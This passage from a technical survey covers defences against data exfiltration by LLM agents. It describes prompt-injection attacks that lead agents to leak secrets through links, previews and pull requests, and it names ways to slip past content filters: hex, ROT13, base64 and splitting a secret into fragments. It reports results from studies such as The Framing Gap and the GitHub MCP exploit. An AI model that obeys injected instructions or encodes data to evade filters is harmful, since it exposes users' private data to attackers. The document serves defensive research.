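The choice of link worked best, but accuracy fell to 50% when the page offered 16 distinct options. SNOOP therefore uses a series of narrower questions, each with few options.

In the main experiment, SNOOP targeted Codex and three other agents, each running on three models. It recovered the concepts in 500 Stack Exchange questions with an average F1 of 0.89. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the attacker misses concepts or adds wrong ones. The average covers only the questions for which SNOOP obtained a usable series of choices, about 94% of the total. The researchers placed a link to the probing site on 2,600 pages that agents tended to visit early, which gave SNOOP more opportunities than most real attackers would have.

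Four existing defences, including filters on tool inputs and outputs, lowered the scores by no more than 0.03. The requests contained no private text for a filter to detect, and each link was relevant to the user's task.

The experiment didn't include Anthropic's or OpenAI's URL rule. Anthropic's current rule should stop the agent from moving between SNOOP's pages, since the agent can't open links it finds there. OpenAI's rule should stop SNOOP from using newly created addresses, but a website could change the content at addresses already in the index.

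The researchers' own defence fetches every link on a page, whatever the user asked, and saves the results. The agent then chooses among the local copies, so its choice isn't visible to the website. If the agent needs something else, the system mixes that request with others chosen at random. This reduced SNOOP's F1 on the Stack Exchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39. The attacker still recovered most of the correct concepts, but mixed with many wrong ones.

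The defence multiplied page fetches by 4.3 on the Stack Exchange questions and by 4.5 on a set of multi-turn conversations. The language model took about 1.3 times as long to run. This overhead may be reasonable for an agent researching a medical or legal question, but websites might object to the extra traffic if many agents used the defence.

### Link previews

An agent can also leak data through a URL that it never opens. Many chat applications request each linked page as soon as a message arrives so that they can show a preview. If a malicious instruction has led the agent to write a link containing private data, the attacker receives the data without the user clicking anything.

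PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* demonstrated this with the open-source agent OpenClaw, which was vulnerable in its default configuration for the messaging app Telegram. Telegram made the request, so a URL rule on the agent's fetch tool wouldn't have stopped it. A proxy around the agent's sandbox wouldn't have stopped it either if the operator had allowed the agent to send messages through Telegram.

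OpenClaw's users can prevent the leak by setting `linkPreview` to false for Telegram. Slack has similar settings, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, which a program can turn off when it posts a message, as Willison (2024) noted. Without previews, the data leaves only if the user clicks the link. To keep previews for harmless pages, the program that posts the agent's messages could apply a URL rule to every link and remove any that the agent composed.

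## Inspecting the content of outgoing requests

In the Codex example, curl sends the commit in the request body, and rules about hosts and URLs don't examine the body. Content inspection searches an outgoing request for secrets or other sensitive data, then blocks the request, removes the data or alerts someone. Companies have long used this method on email and office networks, where it is called data loss prevention. A proxy needs TLS interception to inspect encrypted traffic, but a harness or tool server doesn't because it handles the request before encryption.

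### How a filter recognises a secret

The simplest filter has a list of secrets and searches each request for exact copies. It causes few false alarms, since a long random key almost never appears by chance, but someone has to give it every secret it should protect.

Pattern rules can find secrets that nobody listed. An example rule from Gitleaks, a tool that scans code for secrets, matches the word "secret" followed within 20 characters by a string of 20 to 120 letters, digits and certain symbols. The rule misses the same string if the label is "token", and it can match a harmless identifier.

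Other rules look for randomness, which they measure as Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. Gitleaks can combine a pattern with an entropy range, such as 4.5 to 4.7. In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues tested a filter that blocks URL parameters longer than 10 characters that score above 4.0, because API keys typically score between 4.5 and 5.5.

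An attacker can stay under that threshold by encoding a key in hexadecimal, which has only 16 symbols and so never scores above 4.0, however long the key is. Splitting the key into strings of 16 or fewer characters also works, because strings that short can't score above 4.0 either. Some harmless strings, such as the signatures in download links, look as random as a key.

A filter can decode a request before searching it for secrets. Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* describes a code scanner that decodes base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding and gzip compression, then applies its rules again. It can also check whether a credential still works, which helps separate real leaks from old or dummy keys. The scanner decodes only one layer, so it would miss data encoded twice, as the Nx malware's was. Decoding more layers would take more computing time and wouldn't help against encryption.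 An agent with a shell can encrypt a file with a key that the attacker supplied, leaving the filter nothing to match. Blocking all data that the filter can't read would prevent this, but it would also block many legitimate uploads.

Some sensitive data has no fixed form to search for. For example, an agent can summarise a confidential report without repeating any of its sentences. It can even reveal information by leaving data unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider asks an agent to clean up a shared page containing real and invented private records. The agent refuses to delete the real records, which shows the outsider which ones are real.

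### An experiment with a canary secret

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) compared content inspection with several other defences. They gave an agent a canary, a made-up secret that unlocks nothing, and told it not to reveal the secret to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted host. The user then asked for a summary of a web page. The agent made one decision, either to finish or to post data to an address. Its tools were mocks that recorded what it tried to do without connecting to anything.

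Each trial had two runs, one with a clean page and one with a poisoned page. The attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when given the clean page and leaked it when given the poisoned one. The six models were OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini and four small open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

The researchers began with ten kinds of plainly worded attack, including direct orders, hidden text and false claims of urgency. None worked on gpt-4o in 200 trials. The other models leaked the secret in 10% to 26% of trials.

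They then rewrote the attack so that sending the secret looked like a routine part of the task. gpt-4o leaked the secret in every trial of two new versions, one presenting it as a signature that the agent had to attach to its summary and the other as a configuration value. A third version, which gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted host's, worked in 70% of trials. Two versions that described the secret as a required authentication or schema field never worked on gpt-4o, but they worked on gpt-4o-mini in 85% and 50% of trials. Across all eight versions, including the original, gpt-4o leaked the secret 40% of the time.

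Small changes in wording mattered a lot, with success rates for five paraphrases of the signature attack ranging from 0% to 100%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of them would succeed about 96% of the time. Inventing a new pretext was harder, and 13 new pages produced no leaks in 130 trials.

#### Encodings against the filter

The first filter refused any request to an untrusted host that contained the exact secret. Rahman and Kim defined a leak through a request in the same way, so the filter stops every plaintext leak by definition. They therefore tested it with versions of the signature attack that asked gpt-4o to encode the secret. A second filter removed separators and undid several encodings before searching for the secret.

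| Form of the secret | Leaked, no filter | Leaked, exact match | Leaked, decoding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| **Average of the above** | **56.7%** | **50.0%** | **0%** |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
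| Caesar shift of three | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Exact matching lowered the average only from 56.7% to 50.0%, and all of the improvement came from the plain version. The decoding filter stopped all six forms in the first group, but again only because the researchers had written it to undo them. It failed every time against ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Adding ROT13 to the filter would be easy, but an attacker could then choose another encoding.

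The zeros in the last two rows aren't evidence that the filter works, because gpt-4o didn't leak the secret in those forms even without it. In a separate test, the model failed to produce correct base32 in ten attempts. That limitation wouldn't prevent leaks from an agent with a shell, which can run a program to do the encoding.

#### Defences that ignore the content

Rahman and Kim also tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. They used a different test program from the gpt-4o experiments, so the results aren't directly comparable. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 32.5% of trials with SecAlign and 21.2% with an ordinary Llama model. They succeeded in 38.8% with the web page in a separate untrusted channel but without SecAlign's training. Rahman and Kim don't rank the three set-ups because they ran each only once, and two runs of an identical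 gpt-4o experiment had given success rates of 32% and 40%. SecAlign resisted the simpler attack it was designed for in all 20 trials, so incorrect set-up doesn't explain why the rewritten attacks succeeded. Its developers had trained it to follow text instructions, not to protect a secret while using tools.

An allowlist of destinations reduced the success rate to 0%, whatever the encoding, because the agent could send data only to the trusted host, and the attacker was assumed to be unable to receive anything there. The experiment therefore did not test leaks through shared services, such as the Cowork leak.

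The rate was also 0% with a planner/reader split, in which one model chooses the action without seeing the page and another reads the page without access to the secret. This result also follows largely from the design, since the reader can't leak a secret it doesn't have. The paper reports no leaks in 100 plainly worded attacks, but elsewhere mentions one slip by the planner in 100. The agent still usefully summarized nine of ten clean pages. Tasks where the next action depends on the page's contents would be harder for this design.

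Two other defences had a 0% attack success rate in tests, although their design doesn't guarantee this. No rewritten attack worked in 120 trials when the instructions forbade gpt-4o to transmit the secret "in any form", but 48.8% worked when the instructions listed forbidden actions without that phrase. The consumer version of ChatGPT also resisted the attacks in all 48 valid trials, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

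Inspecting the incoming page worked better than inspecting the outgoing request. A separate model, told what kinds of instruction to look for, flagged all 80 rewritten pages and no clean ones. It also flagged all 30 pages with instructions to use ROT13, Caesar or base32. The attacker has to explain the encoding to the agent in readable language on the page, even if the resulting request is unreadable. A detector without such specific guidance might do worse, and an attacker could also try to mislead the detector.

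#### How far the results apply

The agent made only one decision in each run, so it couldn't try again after a filter refused its request or split the secret across several requests. The secret was also made up and had no legitimate use. It would never appear in harmless traffic, so the lack of false alarms means little. A real access token has to be sent to its own service, so a filter must distinguish proper uses from leaks.

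Most of the models date from 2024, so the success rates don't describe current frontier models, which also differ greatly from one another. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if any run worked. Without added defences, 97.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 and 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.7. The filter's weakness depends less on the model, since any agent that can encode data in a form the filter doesn't check for can get past it.

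### Splitting a secret across requests

*Silent Egress* tested the attack that Rahman and Kim left out, in which the secret is split across multiple requests. Splitting the secret lowered the success rate from 99% to 77%. A run counted as a success if at least one request arrived, so the attacker may have received the complete secret less often than that.

The largest drop, from 97% to 60%, came when the instruction was in the page's description and the agent fetched the page directly instead of through redirects. The agent had to track the fragments over several steps, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

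A filter could search for parts of a secret, but short fragments also appear by chance. Suppose a key has 40 random letters and digits, and the filter blocks any request containing k consecutive characters of it. In N characters of unrelated random text, the expected number of false matches is about

(41 − k) × N / 62ᵏ

| Fragment length the filter looks for | False matches per million characters |
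|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00000015 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 159 |
| 2 | About 10,000 |

Ordinary traffic isn't random, so the real numbers would differ, but the problem grows quickly as the fragments get shorter. The filter could record what the agent has sent and raise an alarm when the fragments cover most of a key, instead of blocking each match. It would have to combine requests to different hosts, and an attacker could still evade it by encoding each fragment. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests this way and limiting how many an agent can make.

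They tested defences only against the simplest version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the page's body, the agent fetched the page directly and the secret left whole. Each defence had 30 runs:

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rule in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
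| Rule and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All defences | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the clearest because the agent tried to leak the secret in every run and the allowlist stopped it each time. But the test was easy, since the attacker's domain was plainly not on the list.

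The redirect rule had no redirects to detect in this version of the attack. The rule also blocked addresses containing certain words, including "collect", which was in the test server's address. An attacker could avoid the block by renaming the page.

The keyword filter blocked addresses containing words such as "secret" and "api_key". The paper's example key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, contains both, but many real keys contain neither. The agent also tried to send the secret in only 23.3% of these runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that it encoded the secret in the other runs, but the encoded secret should then have reached their server, and nothing did.

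The entropy filter had no attempts to block. Lan and colleagues think the model may have avoided random-looking text because of the filter, but they don't describe telling the model about it. The example key scores about 3.85, below the filter's threshold of 4.0, so the filter would have let it through. The 0% results for these two filters therefore provide little evidence that content inspection works.

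### Following data from its source

An agent that needs to visit unfamiliar websites can't rely on a short allowlist, and a filter may not recognise secrets in the agent's requests. Another approach is to track where data comes from. The system marks a secret or private file when the agent reads it, passes the mark on to anything derived from it, and checks for the mark when the agent tries to send something out. The mark remains even if the agent encodes a secret in ROT13 or sends only a four-character fragment of it.

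Kim, Trampert and colleagues built a shell that works this way and describe it in *FLOWSH* (2026). The shell records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, along with what the agent has already read. If the record includes both untrusted content and private data, the shell blocks requests to any server without permission to receive that data. In the Codex example, the issue is untrusted and the commit is private, so the shell would block the upload without examining its contents.

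The researchers tested the shell with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, running each three times. To simulate the worst case, they gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the model had read a malicious instruction. All 40 attacks failed, while all 51 succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything. But with nobody to approve blocked actions, the agent completed only 58.8% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 94.1% in the permissive sandbox. With an ideal approver, it completed 88.2% and needed about 1.2 approvals per completed task.

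The policy in this test allowed the agent to send private data anywhere if it had read only trusted content, so it might have allowed the leak in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the malicious prompt came from the user. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter policy could remove this exception but would require more approvals.

#### Why this needs access to the agent

A network proxy receives only the finished request, which doesn't show which files its contents came from. Monitoring the operating system helps by showing which files a program opened. Kashyap and colleagues built a monitor called Argus that works without changes to the agent. Once a command reads a protected file and returns the output, Argus marks the agent and all its later commands for the rest of the session, because the model might copy the secret into any of them. After that, being on the general allowlist no longer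 automatically qualifies a host, and a language model must judge the request unless the user's own instructions named the destination.

Argus treats all these commands alike because it can't tell which ones use the secret. Access to the harness would show which documents entered the model's context, but not which of them influenced a particular request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a tracker currently has to assume the model's output depends on every input. After enough steps, almost everything has the same marks, so they no longer help distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones.

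*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this spread in simulated groups of agents. Keeping sensitive work with a few agents, or letting agents exchange data directly instead of through intermediaries, slowed the spread but couldn't prevent it. The simulations used no language models and assumed that no one could remove a mark. In practice, someone would have to decide when data is safe to release.

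Finer tracking would show which inputs influenced a response. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes one method, which identifies the influential messages and generates the response again from those alone, so that the new response needs only their marks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests studying the model's internal workings, but treats reliable tracking through a model as an open research problem. A company that uses a closed commercial agent usually can't do either, because the product doesn't give it the necessary access.

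Knowing the data's source can also make content inspection more accurate. Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, marks private records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something. A separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records, looking for paraphrases and revealing omissions as well as exact copies. It is not given the conversation, in which an attacker might have misled the agent. In tests, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. The tests covered manipulation through ordinary requests but excluded prompt injection.

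### Accidents, alerts and evidence

Inspection works best against accidental leaks, because nobody is trying to disguise the data. If an honest user asks an agent to email a settings file that contains a password, the password will probably be in plain text. A pattern rule can catch it even though the destination is legitimate.

GitHub's remote MCP server, which gives agents tools for working with GitHub, scans what they send to public repositories and blocks calls that contain exposed secrets (GitHub, 2025). Users can generally override the block if they meant to send the data. According to GitHub's documentation, the protection also covers private repositories with its Advanced Security product. In May 2026, GitHub made a related tool generally available that lets agents scan code for secrets before committing it (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also presents the blocking as a defence against prompt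 injection, but an injected instruction could have the agent encode the secret first so that the scan misses it.

An administrator can also place a fake access key, called a canary, among the agent's files and have the filter raise an alarm if the key appears in a request. No legitimate task needs the key, so an alarm is strong evidence that something is wrong. The lack of an alarm proves little, because the agent may have encoded the key. If a filter finds a real key in a request that has already left, the owner can cancel the key before the attacker has used it much.

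It is unclear how often false alarms from broader rules would interrupt realistic work, because neither *The Framing Gap* nor *Silent Egress* measured this. A company could run a new rule in logging mode first, count the harmless requests it flags, and turn on blocking only if the number is manageable.

Even if the filter missed a leak, investigators can check stored requests for encodings that it didn't cover, combine fragments from several requests, and identify which keys to revoke. The logs need strict access controls and a limited retention period, since they may contain the same secrets that the filter is meant to protect.

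Investigators who also have the agent's records can look beyond matching text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that uses an agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and stored memories to reconstruct how information moved through the agent. NeuroTaint looks for similar meaning as well as similar words. If it finds neither, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the action without the suspicious input. This test can reveal an instruction that changed where the agent sent its data but left no text in the request. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, also emphasises that an input can cause harm through its influence as well as its content.

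On Cai and colleagues' benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint identified these connections with an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an existing method. NeuroTaint runs after the event, so it can't stop a leak, but it can help investigators find the page or email that started one.

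## Structured actions in place of a shell

A developer can give an agent structured actions instead of a shell. The model only fills in typed fields, and trusted code builds the network request. Without a shell, the agent can't run a script to encode a secret or choose a program to send it. The protection depends on which fields the model controls.

### One task in three forms

Suppose an agent has to tell a team whether a project's tests passed. A developer could let it send the report in any of these ways:

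| Form | What the model writes | What a malicious instruction can change |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | A line that feeds the report to curl, with an address | The program, the destination and the content |
| Tool with a free URL field | `send_report(url, text)` | The destination and the content |
| Tool with a fixed list | `post_report(channel, passed, text)`, where the channel is "builds" or "releases" | The choice between the two channels, and the content |

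The tool with a free URL field stops the agent from starting other programs, but the agent can still send anything in its context to any address. A type check on the field would not prevent this, because an attacker's address can be well formed. The developer could add a domain list or a URL provenance rule, but the protection would then come from that rule rather than from the structured tool.

With the fixed list, the model writes only the channel name "builds". Trusted code looks up the address for that name in a table that the model can't edit, then adds the credential. The code rejects the call if the model writes an address in the channel field, and none of the permitted values leads to the attacker's server.

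The text field can still carry data to anyone who reads the channel. If the field allows 500 characters, the agent can send 3,000 bits in base64, enough for twelve 240-bit access tokens. The yes-or-no field carries only one bit. A developer could remove the text field and report only the numbers of passed and failed tests, but the team would lose the explanation of what went wrong. Keeping the text is safe only if everyone who reads the channel is allowed to see everything the agent can read.

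*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version, the action selector. The model translates a user's request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results, so text in the results can't influence it. This suits a customer-service chatbot that fetches an order link or opens a settings page, but not work in which each step depends on the result of the last.

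The predefined actions also have to be safe in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant limited to `find` and `mv`. A malicious instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### The GitHub MCP case

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak that used only structured actions. GitHub's MCP server gives agents typed tools for reading issues, reading files and opening pull requests. All of them contact GitHub, but the model chooses the repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack, which used a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones:

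1. The attacker posts an issue containing malicious instructions in the public repository, where anyone may post.
2. The user asks Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Claude reads the issue and follows its instructions to collect information from the private repositories.
4. Claude opens a pull request in the public repository that contains the information.

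The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America. By default, the app asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Every tool worked as described, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching its server. An allowlist or a credential placeholder wouldn't have helped either, since every request was an authorised call to GitHub. GitHub added its scan for exposed secrets three months later, but that scan looks for strings such as keys and wouldn't detect a salary.

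Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits each session to one repository. Once the agent has read issues in the public repository, trusted code blocks calls to any other repository, so the attack fails at step 3. The rule also prevents legitimate work across repositories, such as copying a fix from one to another. It doesn't protect private data that the agent gets from other sources, such as an email tool. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but a developer could write this one in a few lines of code.

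### Deciding on the steps before reading the data

The GitHub agent chose its later calls after reading a stranger's text. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model instead commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks the model to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe." The model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John's address, and leaves the email's body blank. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body, so John might receive a false schedule or something he shouldn't see.

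A fixed plan protects less when the attacker is the intended recipient. If a user asks the agent to answer an email with the information the sender requested, the reply has to go to the sender. Hidden text in the email could make the agent look up other sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, also separates reading from acting. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model refers to by name. An ordinary program inserts the value when it carries out the call. Rahman and Kim's experiment tested a simple design of this kind, a planner/reader split that leaked nothing under rewritten attacks.

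This protects the choice of action but not always its arguments. Suppose the privileged model uses the quarantined model to find John's address in an email thread. A malicious message in the thread could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would then send the schedule there without seeing the address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds checks on where each argument came from. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. A custom interpreter runs the program, records the origin of every value and checks a policy before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what these checks can stop. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted email, so it can block the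 call even though the program is meant to send an email at that point.

The interpreter is hard to verify. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's exceptions and loose typing make it difficult to prove where information can flow, and recommends a purpose-built language with simpler conditions and bounded loops.

### Labels that decide who may receive data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, lets the agent revise its plan as it works. As *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* explains, FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one recording whether it is trusted and the other listing who may read it. If the agent combines x and y, the result is untrusted if either one is, and its permitted readers are

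readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

FIDES normally stores untrusted text in variables, as in the dual-model pattern. The planning model can open a variable, but everything it decides afterwards then counts as untrusted. In the policy used for the tests below, FIDES allows the agent to send data d to a set of recipients R if at least one of these conditions holds:

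- The decision to send and the choice of recipients are both trusted.
- R ⊆ readers(d), meaning that every recipient may already read the data.

For example, a user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the manager, whose address the user supplies. One of the emails comes from an attacker, who wrote only to the user. It tells the agent to forward a confidential email to an outside address. The result depends on what the agent has read and where the recipient's address came from:

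| Attempted call | Decision and recipient | May the recipient already read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the manager, with the emails still in variables | Both from the user | No, since the manager didn't receive the attacker's email | Allowed |
| Forward the confidential email to the attacker, after opening the variables | Both influenced by the attacker's email | No | Refused |
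| Send the summary to an address that the quarantined model took from an email | Decision from the user, recipient from the email | No | Refused |
| Send the summary to the manager, after opening the variables | Made after reading untrusted text | No | Refused |

FIDES blocks the attacker's address without having to identify the email as an attack. The last row shows the drawback of this approach, where the agent is doing what the user asked but FIDES can't determine whether the attacker's text influenced the decision.

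For tasks that depend on what an email contains, FIDES can limit what the planner learns. If the user wants a calendar event only when someone has asked for a meeting, the quarantined model can answer yes or no. A policy may allow the planner to act on that answer because an attacker can influence only one bit. The paper's main tests did not include this feature.

The labels don't ensure that the summary is accurate, since the attacker's email could still cause the quarantined model to leave something out. FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions, so someone who can observe which tools the agent uses may learn something about the private data. Like Kim and colleagues' shell, FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, so it might not stop a malicious prompt that the user pastes in.

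### How FIDES and CaMeL performed

Researchers have tested these designs mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. To measure security, they plant an attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads during the task.

In the original tests of FIDES, from May 2025, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running on GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. These counts exclude cases the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, such as an attack marked successful after the policy had blocked it.

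The checks greatly reduced how many ordinary tasks the agents completed:

| Suite | Tasks whose steps depend on the data read | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |

FIDES lost the most in banking and Slack, where the right next step often depends on what the agent has just read. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

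Members of the same Microsoft team later asked how often a person would have to step in. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and rules. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. These are the results with GPT-5:

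| Agent | Tasks completed, with approvals | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

When agents could ask the user for approval, the labelled systems completed more tasks than the basic agent and interrupted the user less. Prudentia used far more text in its prompts. With GPT-4o, it cost about 3.9 cents per office task, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES.

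Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject every malicious request, which is optimistic given how few testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did so. Endorsement also makes each mistake more serious, because Prudentia then treats the whole text as trusted. Fewer prompts might make people more careful, but the study didn't involve real users.

Published reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. In a June 2026 rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test set-up, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports a large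 loss of utility with CaMeL's policies on.

With the policies off, separating the models wasn't enough to stop attacks in the same reruns. In one category, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against an agent running on MiMo-v2.5. In two other trials, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, which gave the file's author control of the tools again.

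The labels also have to stay attached to the data at every step. In July 2026, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reported that CaMeL's code lost them when the quarantined model extracted values. It found that 23.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with none in CaMeL's strict mode.

### Rules written for each task

FIDES and CaMeL need someone to label the data and write policies for the tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, in which a language model writes a narrow set of rules for each request. The rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows.

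In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in an email from Alice. The rules change as the agent works:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The rule-writing model proposes three more tools. This widens the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient, which takes effect automatically.
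4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent refuses the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The malicious message might also fool the rule-writing model into proposing permission to send email. Progent guards against this by comparing the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

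A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver for logical formulas makes this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Any other change goes to an approver, which can be a person or an automatic setting.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and roughly maintained the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The researchers simulated a careless user by having the approver accept every expansion, so the solver's warnings had no effect and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well the rule-writing model resisted the attacks. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed throughout the task, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

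Two later tests of Progent had different results. In *SecureClaw*'s June 2026 rerun, at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In August, *Bounded Agents* (2026) reported no successful attacks when Progent used handwritten policies. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks.

Structured tools make such rules easy to write because the recipient is a separate field. ClawGuard extends the idea to agents that have a shell. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, have a language model derive rules from the user's request before the agent calls any tool, and the user confirms them. The rules cover three things:

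- Commands and other tool calls
- File paths
- Network destinations

ClawGuard refuses a call if any part of it matches a forbidden pattern, allows it if every part matches a permitted one, and otherwise asks the user. If the user asks the agent to fix one module, the agent might get access to that module's files instead of the whole project. The command rules match text, so they share the weaknesses of other command checks, although ClawGuard asks the user about commands that look disguised.

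Zhao and colleagues tested five models with and without ClawGuard. On AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, the models resisted at least 92.78% of attacks on their own and 100% with ClawGuard. Attacks hidden in skills were harder to stop. The models resisted 56.67% of them on their own and 86.67% with ClawGuard. For attacks in MCP tool descriptions, ClawGuard raised resistance from 62.10% to 89.50% on one benchmark and from 75.86% to 94.21% on another.

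Both systems depend on the rule-writing model interpreting the task correctly. A request to "deal with this issue" doesn't specify which files or sites the agent will need, so the model has to predict them. Rules that are too narrow interrupt the user, and rules that are too broad permit calls that an attacker can use. Some of Progent's failures on a second benchmark, ASB, involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions matched the task so closely that Shi and colleagues doubt a person could have identified them.

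The risk is greatest when the request itself is malicious, a case both papers exclude. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a model that derived rules from the prompt could have added the attacker's address to the permitted destinations, and the employee would probably have confirmed it.

### What a coding agent loses without a shell

A programmer's next step usually depends on the last result, such as a compiler error or a failed test. In FIDES's terms, most of the work depends on data the agent has just read, and much of that data comes from strangers. Banking and Slack tasks depend on such data to a lesser extent, yet FIDES with GPT-4o completed only about half of them, so coding would probably suffer at least as much.

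Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a coding agent that reads documentation, installs packages and submits changes. In their safest design, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. An attacker would struggle to fit an instruction into that format, but the agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on when they use unfamiliar code.

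Few studies have directly measured these losses. AgentDojo has no programming tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that includes a simulated version of the code-hosting site GitLab. Prudentia stopped every attack there without needing any approvals, but the user's tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post.

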